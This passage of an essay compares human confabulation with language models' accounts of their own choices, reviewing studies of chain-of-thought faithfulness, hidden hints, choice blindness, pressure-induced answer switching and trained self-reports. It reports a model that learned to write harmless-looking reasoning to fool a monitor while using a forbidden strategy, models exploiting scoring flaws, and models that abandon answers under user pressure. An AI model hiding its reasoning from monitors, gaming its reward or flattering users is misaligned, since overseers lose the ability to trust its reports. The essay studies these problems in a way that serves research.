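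The evidence for this part of the theory is mostly indirect. Doris cites a study in which cancer patients who felt more in control were less anxious and depressed. He also cites research in which married people put their chance of divorce at 10 per cent on average, while scientific estimates were often between 40 and 60 per cent. He suggests that such illusions keep people working at their health and their marriages, though he says he is speculating about marriage. But patients may feel more in control because they are coping well, and contented couples are right to think they are less likely than average to divorce.

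Relying on other people also carries a risk. According to Doris, an account mainly has to satisfy the people one is talking to, and it need not be accurate. In the Swedish survey, which was a conversation of this kind, the experimenter's false account prevailed about half the time. Friends can also agree on a flattering story. To test Doris's claim, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss their values with friends and then track their behavior for several months. If they behaved no differently from a group that had no such discussion, that would count against the claim.

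### Self-descriptions as commitments

The philosopher Victoria McGeer bases people's authority about themselves on what they do next. When someone says that she values honesty, she gives others a reason to expect honesty from her, and they trust what she says about herself to the extent that she lives up to it. Strijbos and de Bruin develop this idea. They drop the premise that endorsing a value requires having acted from it, and instead require a person to keep her words and conduct consistent, which she can do by changing either one to fit the other.

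In one thought experiment, a shopper named Josephine picks the stockings on the far right because of their position but says she chose them for the knit. She then keeps the knit in mind, buys only that kind from then on, and recommends it to her friends. Her explanation of the first choice is still false, but when she says a year later that she likes this knit, she has earned the right to be believed by acting on that preference. Patients with Korsakoff's amnesia, by contrast, don't act in line with the stories they tell, or take precautions against their bad memories, such as keeping a diary.

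Several findings suggest that people can do what Josephine does. Students who defended a false political answer were still closer to it a week later, and the class on meat apparently changed what students bought. In an experiment that Cushman describes in his work on rationalization, Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who believed they had chosen Greece came to like it more. They had not really chosen anything, so the supposed choice cannot simply have revealed an existing preference.

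There is less evidence that people correct what they say about themselves. De Bruin and Strijbos predict that shoppers who learned about the effect of position would mention it if they repeated the task. This fits poorly with Nisbett and Schachter's shock experiment, whose participants tended to think the experimenter's explanation applied to other people. De Bruin and Strijbos reply that the experiments tested whether people knew the causes of their choices, not whether they could adjust once someone told them. They think a video of the card trick would convince most people whose photographs had been swapped.

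People also need to know which influences to guard against. Strijbos and de Bruin suggest that courts could have rules about the state of judges' desks, because in one experiment people sitting at a dirty desk judged moral offences more harshly. Later studies of disgust suggest that this influence may not exist, so a judge who tidied her desk might not be protecting defendants from anything, and she might feel less need to look for other influences. De Bruin and Strijbos accept the general point. Living up to what one says about oneself requires understanding one's own dispositions well, so if people are often wrong about what influences them, they will also be worse at keeping their commitments.

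To test directly whether stating a value affects behavior, researchers could ask some people, chosen at random, to state and defend one. Weeks later, they could compare how these people and people who had stated nothing behave in a setting that participants do not connect with the statement. Strandberg and colleagues' study does not settle the question because it measured later questionnaire answers, not behavior.

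### Whether confabulating does any good

If people's accounts can shape what they do later, confabulating may sometimes help them. Bortolotti argues that it can help people keep a coherent picture of themselves and feel in charge of their lives. The philosopher Jesse Summers argues that a person who looks for a good reason for something she has already done may notice considerations that she then acts on. But these benefits do not make the original explanation true. As Jefferson notes in a paper on confabulation and morality, people who confabulate lack knowledge about themselves and their past.

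In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman makes the bolder claim that instincts, habits and social norms often contain useful information that a person's reasoning lacks. She can extract it by working out which beliefs and desires would have made her behaviour rational, and then adopting them. In Fiji, for instance, a taboo forbids pregnant women to eat certain seafood, most of it toxic. A woman who follows the taboo might conclude that she avoids a fish because it is dangerous. She would be wrong about her motive but probably right about the danger, and could then keep the fish away from her baby as well.

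Cushman compares this to Bayesian inference, in which someone judges a belief by how plausible it was to begin with and how well it would explain what happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman starts out thinking the fish is as likely to be dangerous as safe. She assumes that someone acting on reasons would avoid a dangerous fish 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. Having avoided it, she calculates:

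probability that the fish is dangerous = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

But she was following a taboo, not acting on reasons of this kind, so her conclusion is only as reliable as the taboo. If the taboo covered safe fish as often as toxic ones, her avoidance would be no evidence either way, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

This matters for moral values because the process can turn a bias into an opinion. If the director works out what would have made it rational to hire Tim, she will conclude that he was the better candidate. Cushman accepts that the process sometimes goes wrong and claims only that it serves biological fitness on average, which is not what people usually want from their values.

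Two published replies dispute other parts of the theory. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, argue that rationalization sometimes leads to better-adapted decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate, whereas Cushman expects the new beliefs to be mostly true. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how much rationalization there is to explain. The holiday experiment supports Cushman's claim that people adopt desires to fit what they think they have done, but does not show that they benefit from doing so. If they do, people should plan worse when they can't rationalize, which researchers could test.

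### Verdicts that earlier reasoning has shaped

Hanno Sauer and Peter Railton question the assumption that reasons play no part in quick moral verdicts. Sauer describes moral intuitions as educated because people's earlier reasoning can train their later automatic responses. Railton argues that feelings belong to a system that learns from experience, so a sense that something is wrong may reflect evidence a person cannot list.

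A nurse who once thought hard about confidentiality may now refuse automatically to discuss a patient with a caller. If someone asks why, she thinks of the reason only after refusing, but it may be the same reason she learned to refuse in the first place. If so, her justification is post hoc, but her value still explains what she did. If such cases are common, the dumbfounding interviews and similar studies give weaker support to the premise that people cannot tell why they act as they do.

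The idea is hard to test, because almost any verdict could have some forgotten reasoning behind it. One check is whether the verdict changes when the reason no longer applies. If the nurse still refuses to talk after the patient has given permission, her habit no longer responds to the reason that justified it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are also discouraging, because the order in which cases were presented still affected philosophers' verdicts despite their years of reasoning about such cases. Education may improve intuitions more when they concern situations that people meet every day and get feedback on.

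### Three responses to the parity argument

The parity argument's conclusion is that if confabulation discredits an AI's endorsements, it also discredits human ones. People troubled by this can respond in at least three ways.

One option is to keep the strict standard, on which an endorsement counts only if the value produced the behaviour that the speaker uses it to explain. Someone who does this can apply the standard equally to people and AI systems and accept that much human endorsement fails. The student's endorsement fails if her group's disapproval stopped her buying meat, even if she never eats it again.

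This response is consistent, but it has serious drawbacks. People rely on one another's stated values when they make promises, choose partners and elect governments, and they would have to discount those statements without knowing by how much. They could seldom apply the standard, since outside an experiment they rarely know what produced a particular act. Under this standard, someone who forgets a value overnight would also count the same as someone who lives by it for forty years, if neither was acting from it at the start.

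One response, which McGeer, Strijbos and de Bruin point towards, is to judge an endorsement by whether professing the value influences what the person does later. This rejects the parity argument's premise that a mismatch between account and cause discredits an endorsement. The student meets this standard if, after saying that factory farming is cruel, she turns down meat when nobody from the class is there.

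But nobody can apply this standard at the moment someone speaks, which is when others usually have to decide whether to believe her. It also accepts values that a person acquired through manipulation. If the participant in the Swedish survey had later campaigned for surveillance, her endorsement would have met the standard, even though it came from a slip of paper. And the standard does nothing for people who were owed a true explanation. The director may count years of experience scrupulously from now on, but Arya still lost a job because of a bias and was told that she lacked experience. Anyone who adopts this standard needs a separate rule against false explanations.

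One approach is to judge each of a person's stated values separately. The experiments suggest that people have no single rate of error, which the premise that their accounts go wrong to the same extent as an AI's requires. People did well when they explained how they chose homes and badly when the position of an item had influenced them. De Bruin and Strijbos make a similar point about individuals, who may be reliable about themselves in general but not when they are drunk, under stress or trying to impress. On this approach, someone's claim to care about animals is judged by evidence of how she treats them, and a good result doesn't guarantee that she is also honest.

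This way of judging fits the evidence best but takes the most work. Someone has to collect a varied record of what a person does, including when the value is inconvenient. For young people or rare situations, there may be no record. A person who says she would hide a refugee from the police may never face that choice. Judging this way also means giving up a general answer to the parity argument. Anyone who wants to compare people with an AI system would have to pick a value and put both through the same tests.

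## The same tests on language models

Researchers have run versions of several of the human experiments on language models, but the procedures often differ in ways that make the results hard to compare. For example, a model can usually reread its earlier answer word for word, whereas people handed the wrong photograph had to rely on memory. Much of this work has appeared only as preprints, and some of it tested models that developers have since replaced.

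### What a model's account of itself is

A language model generates text in small pieces, computing each piece from all the text before it. When a user asks why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation in the same way. That explanation may describe what produced the answer, or it may be the one people usually give for such an answer, since the model learned from what people wrote.

Developers can also have a model write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought, resembles the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon studied. The written reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer, but it doesn't have to.

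*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions a chain of thought would have to meet to be a faithful explanation. Suppose a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

- Each step should matter to the answer. If someone changed the step about the third side to a false one and the model still answered 30, that step would be decoration.
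- The answer should come from the steps. Suppose the question contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32 cm, and the model writes the same steps but answers 32 without mentioning the hint. The steps then don't explain the answer.
- The chain should include every cause that was critical to the answer, though it can leave out details of the computation.
- The reasoning should be sound. Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly, because a model may really reason badly, and an accurate account of bad reasoning would be unsound.

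A chain of thought can fail these tests because a model carries out many computations at once, while the text presents a single sequence. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Jack Lindsey and others traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying. That is the standard account of how anyone adds, and Nisbett and Wilson think people explain themselves in much the same way.

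Models can also reach the same answer in several ways. Tamera Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

Some researchers think chains of thought are more informative than these examples suggest. A model may be able to give the square root of 144 without any working but be unable to complete a long task without writing down intermediate steps, and on the long task the writing is part of the computation. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that chains of thought could reveal when a model was exploiting flaws in how it was scored during training. Barez and colleagues agree that chains may be more faithful on hard tasks than on easy ones, but they object to relying on chains without checking them, which they say is common. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject,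 and they estimate that 21.7 per cent build methods or safety arguments that work only if the chains are faithful.

### Hints hidden in the question

An experimenter can plant a cause more easily with a model than with a person, by putting it in the text of the question. In a study that Barez and colleagues describe, Miles Turpin and others arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and their explanations never mentioned the position, just as no shopper mentioned the position of the stockings.

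In a later experiment, Yanda Chen and others included a hint in the question, such as "the answer is C". Models usually gave the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In a different test, James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. Training in reasoning may therefore make chains of thought more faithful, though they still left out many hints.

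These figures do not show how often models' explanations are unfaithful in general, because the researchers, like Nisbett and Wilson, were looking for errors. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava also argue that such tests can make chains of thought look less faithful than they are.

Leaving out a hint also fits the human pattern of confabulation less well than leaving out a position does. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report a cause that is easy to notice and plausible, and a hint such as "the answer is C" is both. A student who copies an answer from the board normally knows she copied it, so if she left this out of her explanation, we would suspect her of hiding it. A model may leave out the hint because it learned from worked solutions, which rarely mention copying, but these experiments do not test that conjecture.

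### Swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions*, a preprint by Wenbin Wu (2026), adapts the choice-blindness experiment to the human preference judgments that developers often use to train AI models. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to make the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer.

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each judged 20 pairs of answers. After ten of their choices, they had to justify the choice on a new page that showed only one answer, under a heading stating that they had selected it. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

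Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the original face experiment. This does not mean that they confabulated the other 91 per cent of the time:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the answer they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
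| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications in the third row are clear confabulations. As in the face experiment, reasons that fit the original choice may be the real ones. Language models first sorted these justifications, and Wu then had the results checked by hand.

Participants may also have had only weak preferences. They agreed with the choices recorded in the dataset 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed something and not said so.

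Wu then tested fifteen models. Each chose between two answers and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 per cent. In one trial from a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed Response A as unhelpful and repetitive and chose B. When told it had chosen A, it praised A as focused and clear and found fault with B.

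Most of these models did far better than the human participants, but the two rates are not comparable. When a model wrote its second reply, its input still contained both answers, along with its choice and reasons. The people had to rely on memory, and the page showed them only one answer, with no label. Few people would be fooled if an experimenter put them in the models' situation by telling them they had chosen the other answer while their written choice and reasons were still in front of them.

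In another version, Wu had the models state their choice as a single letter, without reasons. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still rejected nearly every false attribution. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the attribution against their earlier reasoning, while others went back to the two answers. But the letter was still in the text, so a model could reject the attribution by checking which letter it had given. Neither version tests what a model can report about a choice it has no record of.

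Wu also tested social pressure. The experimenter correctly stated which answer the model had picked, then called the other one much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The median switching rate across thirteen models was 91.4 per cent. (Wu excluded two others because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false attribution.) A model can change its answer while keeping track of the first one, so this is not choice blindness. Wu did not put the human participants under the same pressure, so we can't say whether they would have switched less often. Still, if a preference nearly always changes when a user disagrees, it can guide very little of what the model does.

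### Reports of known preferences

Morris and colleagues had to estimate what guided a person's choices. With a model, researchers can instil the preferences themselves and then ask about them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. For each one, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height.
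2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples never stated the weights.
3. They had the models make new choices for each decision-maker and estimated the weights behind them. These correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the invented weights, so the models had largely learned the preferences.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

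The conversations had to be separate because a model with its own choices in the conversation could work out the weights from them, as an observer would. The weights had to be random so that a model could not guess them using common sense; Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. As a further control, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not been trained on the preferences.

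The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights that actually guided the choices.

| Reports being scored | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same models after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports of preferences nobody had instilled, before the further training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
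| Reports of preferences nobody had instilled, after the further training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models therefore reported something about their preferences that they could not have guessed. The further training used examples from half of the decision-makers and the tests used the other half, so the models were not just repeating answers they had seen. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because common sense can help a model guess preferences it already had, and the training may have partly taught the models how the researchers wanted them to use the scale.

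Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the best human result, which they put at about 0.80, from Morris and colleagues' work. But nobody had trained those people to report their weights. The human figure also averages correlations calculated separately for each person, while the model figures pool hundreds of weights from 100 kinds of choice. The models were not compared with observers who had watched their choices, the hardest test that the people passed.

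The experiment also does not show that the models introspect. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports without drawing on whatever produces their choices. The reports and the choices would then agree because both came from the same training. That might satisfy someone who judges an endorsement by whether words and conduct fit together, but later training could break the fit by changing the reports and leaving the choices as they were.

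Other research gives mixed results. In a form of observer comparison, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses, and each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. But Wu cites experiments in which Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's internal activity, and even the best models detected it only 20 per cent of the time.

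GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Plunkett and colleagues' correlations may not hold for current models, which could be better or worse at describing themselves.

### Moral reasons and the choices they accompany

In these experiments, the models mostly chose between condos or between chatbot answers. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, instead gave thirteen models six moral dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the drug, and collected more than 600 responses. They had other language models sort the justifications into Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles.

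The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses, compared with about 20 per cent in the human norms that Kasat and colleagues used. Each model's justifications also stayed at about the same level across dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it.

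The researchers also compared the justifications with the choices, because a high-scoring justification may have had nothing to do with the choice. Across all the models, the two were fairly strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, repeatedly gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages. This mismatch was smallest in large models trained for reasoning.

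This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it sounds. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts, because someone at any stage can say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. A model that refuses to break the law and cites universal principles may be applying those principles in an unusual way. In a better test, researchers would change the facts that a justification relies on and check whether the model's choice changes too. If the model cites the wife's right to life, they could make her illness trivial.

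Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, came closer to such a test by adding a cause and looking for it in the reasoning. They gave nine models, most of them older ones, factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions with a nudge, which claimed that experts or most people favoured one answer but gave no argument for it. Their main measure compares how often the nudges helped and harmed:

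A = share of wrong answers that a helpful nudge corrected ÷ share of right answers that a misleading nudge overturned

The models averaged 1.58 on factual questions, so they were more likely to accept correction than to be misled. They averaged 1.04 on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to moral pressure the same way regardless of its direction.

That conclusion depends on an answer key that the models matched only 50.3 per cent of the time before any nudge, about the rate expected from coin flips. Suppose a model gives way to 37 per cent of the nudges against its answers. If its answers have no relation to the key, the questions it got "right" are a random selection, so it will give way on about 37 per cent of those and 37 per cent of the rest, and A will be close to 1. This would happen even if the model had sensible reasons for when it gave way, as long as those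 reasons had nothing to do with the key.

Their analysis of written reasoning does not depend on the average for A. Misleading nudges overturned models' answers to moral questions more often when the models wrote a chain of thought first (50.7 per cent, against 37.1 per cent without one). Kim and Flanigan then sorted 500 chains from cases in which a model had given way to the nudge, half of them about moral questions. In 81.6 per cent of the moral chains, the nudge had entered the reasoning. In another 16 per cent, the reasoning reached the answer in the answer key, but the model's final answer followed the nudge.

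The 16 per cent are plainly unfaithful, because the answer contradicts the reasoning. Among the 81.6 per cent, a chain that openly relies on what the experts think may be a faithful account of a badly supported answer. If it gives other grounds for the answer that the experts favour, it is more like the lawyerly reasoning that Haidt attributes to people. Either way, the nudge may have changed the answer through the reasoning, since the models gave way more often when they wrote a chain.

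### Explaining a mistake afterwards

In the human experiments, participants who heard the real explanation often thought it applied to other people. Models seem to accept blame much more readily. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked the models to match each answer to its writer: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The boy had written in the most formal style, and several models usually attributed his answer to an adult. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices.

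DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. But when it saw the answers with no background information, it matched only 23 per cent of them correctly, the lowest share of any model. Its average confidence was the highest, at 88 per cent. Lee concludes that such explanations are better seen as a kind of plausible writing than as a record of how the model judged.

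They may be both. A model that assigns the formal answer to an adult has probably associated formal writing with age, so an explanation that mentions stereotyping could well be correct, even if the judgment was poor. The study does show that a fluent confession is not evidence of a reliable model. The models also had the correct matches when they explained their answers, so an outsider with the same information could have given the same diagnosis.

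Another of Lee's results could support a better test. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 per cent when the prompt described the texts as coming from "a community-college biology final". Because this label was added deliberately and lowered accuracy, researchers could count how many of the model's explanations mention it.

The study also compares two generations of OpenAI models. GPT-4o's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 60 percentage points, while for GPT-5.6 Sol the gap was 1 point. But GPT-5.6 Sol was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so users could not rely on its confidence to tell which answers were right. The study used only three texts and had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have done better.

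### Four differences that bear on parity

Even if people and models made the same mistakes about themselves, the mistakes might not count equally against both, because at least four differences between them could matter. The experiments give some evidence about each difference, but the conclusions below about which side each one favours are inferences.

People remember what they have said, and the false political answers that Swedish students had accepted still influenced them a week later. A model that a researcher accesses directly normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, as in Lee's study. A value it professes to one user can't affect how it treats the next unless someone stores the conversation or trains the model on it. On the view that an endorsement gains its authority by influencing later conduct, this weakens a model's endorsements. But the lack of memory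 also protects the model from lasting manipulation, because a user who talks it out of a position changes only that conversation.

A second difference is that developers can train a model's statements about itself directly, which can separate what it professes from what it does. Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for chains of thought that looked harmless to a monitor, and it learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to use the forbidden strategy. Barez and colleagues argue that people do not normally receive training that separates their words from their thoughts. People do not receive training this precise, but children do learn which reasons adults will accept, and a child praised for saying she shared out of kindness may learn to say it whatever her motive. The difference therefore seems to be one of degree, and it makes a model's professed values weaker evidence when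 developers have rewarded only the words. Training can make a model's statements more trustworthy if developers instead reward accurate reports, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

Training may also pass people's errors on to models. Wu reversed some of the human preferences used to train a system that scores answers. With 10 per cent reversed, the system's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice the errors. But nobody secretly swaps annotators' choices in ordinary work, and an annotator's failure to notice a swap does not prove that the original choice was unreliable.

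People also hold one another to account, which McGeer thinks gives a speaker a reason to live up to what she says about herself. A model has no friendships to lose, though its developer may retrain or withdraw it, so this is a reason to give human endorsements more weight than a model's. But accountability can also make people's explanations worse, because a director who has to answer to a board has a motive to find respectable reasons for hiring Tim. For current models, a user's objection is a poor substitute for accountability, since in Wu's experiment it usually changed the model's answer even though the user gave no argument.

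Finally, researchers can rerun a model or alter it, whereas each person in the experiments that Smith and Miller criticised saw only one version of the situation. Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times with a hint and a hundred times without, and measure the hint's effect on that particular model. They can also change a step in its reasoning or examine its internal activity. These checks make a false explanation easier to catch, so people can base their trust in a model's account on them instead of on how sincere it seems, though the checks don't make the explanation itself more faithful.

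Barez and colleagues use this difference to justify holding models to a stricter standard than people. They argue that we are not allowed to inspect people's thoughts at will, but no comparable rule stops us from looking inside a model. They also argue that outsiders can check people's accounts in important matters against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a chain of thought unchecked. These are good practical reasons to demand more of a model's explanations, but they do not show that an unfaithful explanation is weaker evidence about a model's values than it would be about a person's. The tests also have limits. A model might never have written the edited chain of thought it is given, which makes its response hard to interpret, and the most detailed methods of inspecting internal activity work poorly on very large models.

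### A matched experiment

To compare people and models fairly, researchers would need to give both the same task, the same records and the same chance to act on their stated values. The following design, which combines parts of the existing experiments, would test the value that experience should count for more than charm in hiring.

1. People and models choose between 100 pairs of job candidates, described by the same list of attributes. The order of the candidates varies at random, and some pairs come with a note that a colleague prefers one of them.
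2. Everyone reports how much each attribute counted, and whether the order or the note made a difference. Observers who have seen the same choices make their own estimates.
3. On a few trials, the experimenter credits the participant with the wrong choice. Both people and models can look back at a written record of what they chose and why.
4. Half of the participants, picked at random, then state and defend the principle that experience matters more than charm. The others write about something unrelated.
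5. A week later, in what appears to be a separate task, everyone selects applicants for a volunteer programme, and the more experienced applicant is often the less charming one. The models do this in new conversations, half of which include a transcript of the earlier one.

The third step has to allow a written record. Without it, a person would still remember the choice but the model would not, so researchers could not test the two under the same conditions.

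The researchers would also have to decide what counts as one participant. Running the same model 200 times produces 200 samples from one participant, and comparing them with 200 people would make the result look far more general than it is. The researchers could use many different models or, like Plunkett and colleagues, train copies of a model to have different preferences. They would also need to disguise the last step, because a person or model that recognises a consistency test may behave consistently only for the test.

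Each result would bear on a different part of the parity argument. If people and models misreport the influences on their choices about equally often, that would support the claim that they err to the same extent, at least for this value. If people who defended the principle then favour experienced applicants more than other people do, and the models show no such difference, then people partly make up for their confabulation by acting on the principle they defended, and the models do not. If models that receive a transcript change as much as people do, then the other models did not change because they lacked a record of what they had professed, and a developer could supply one.
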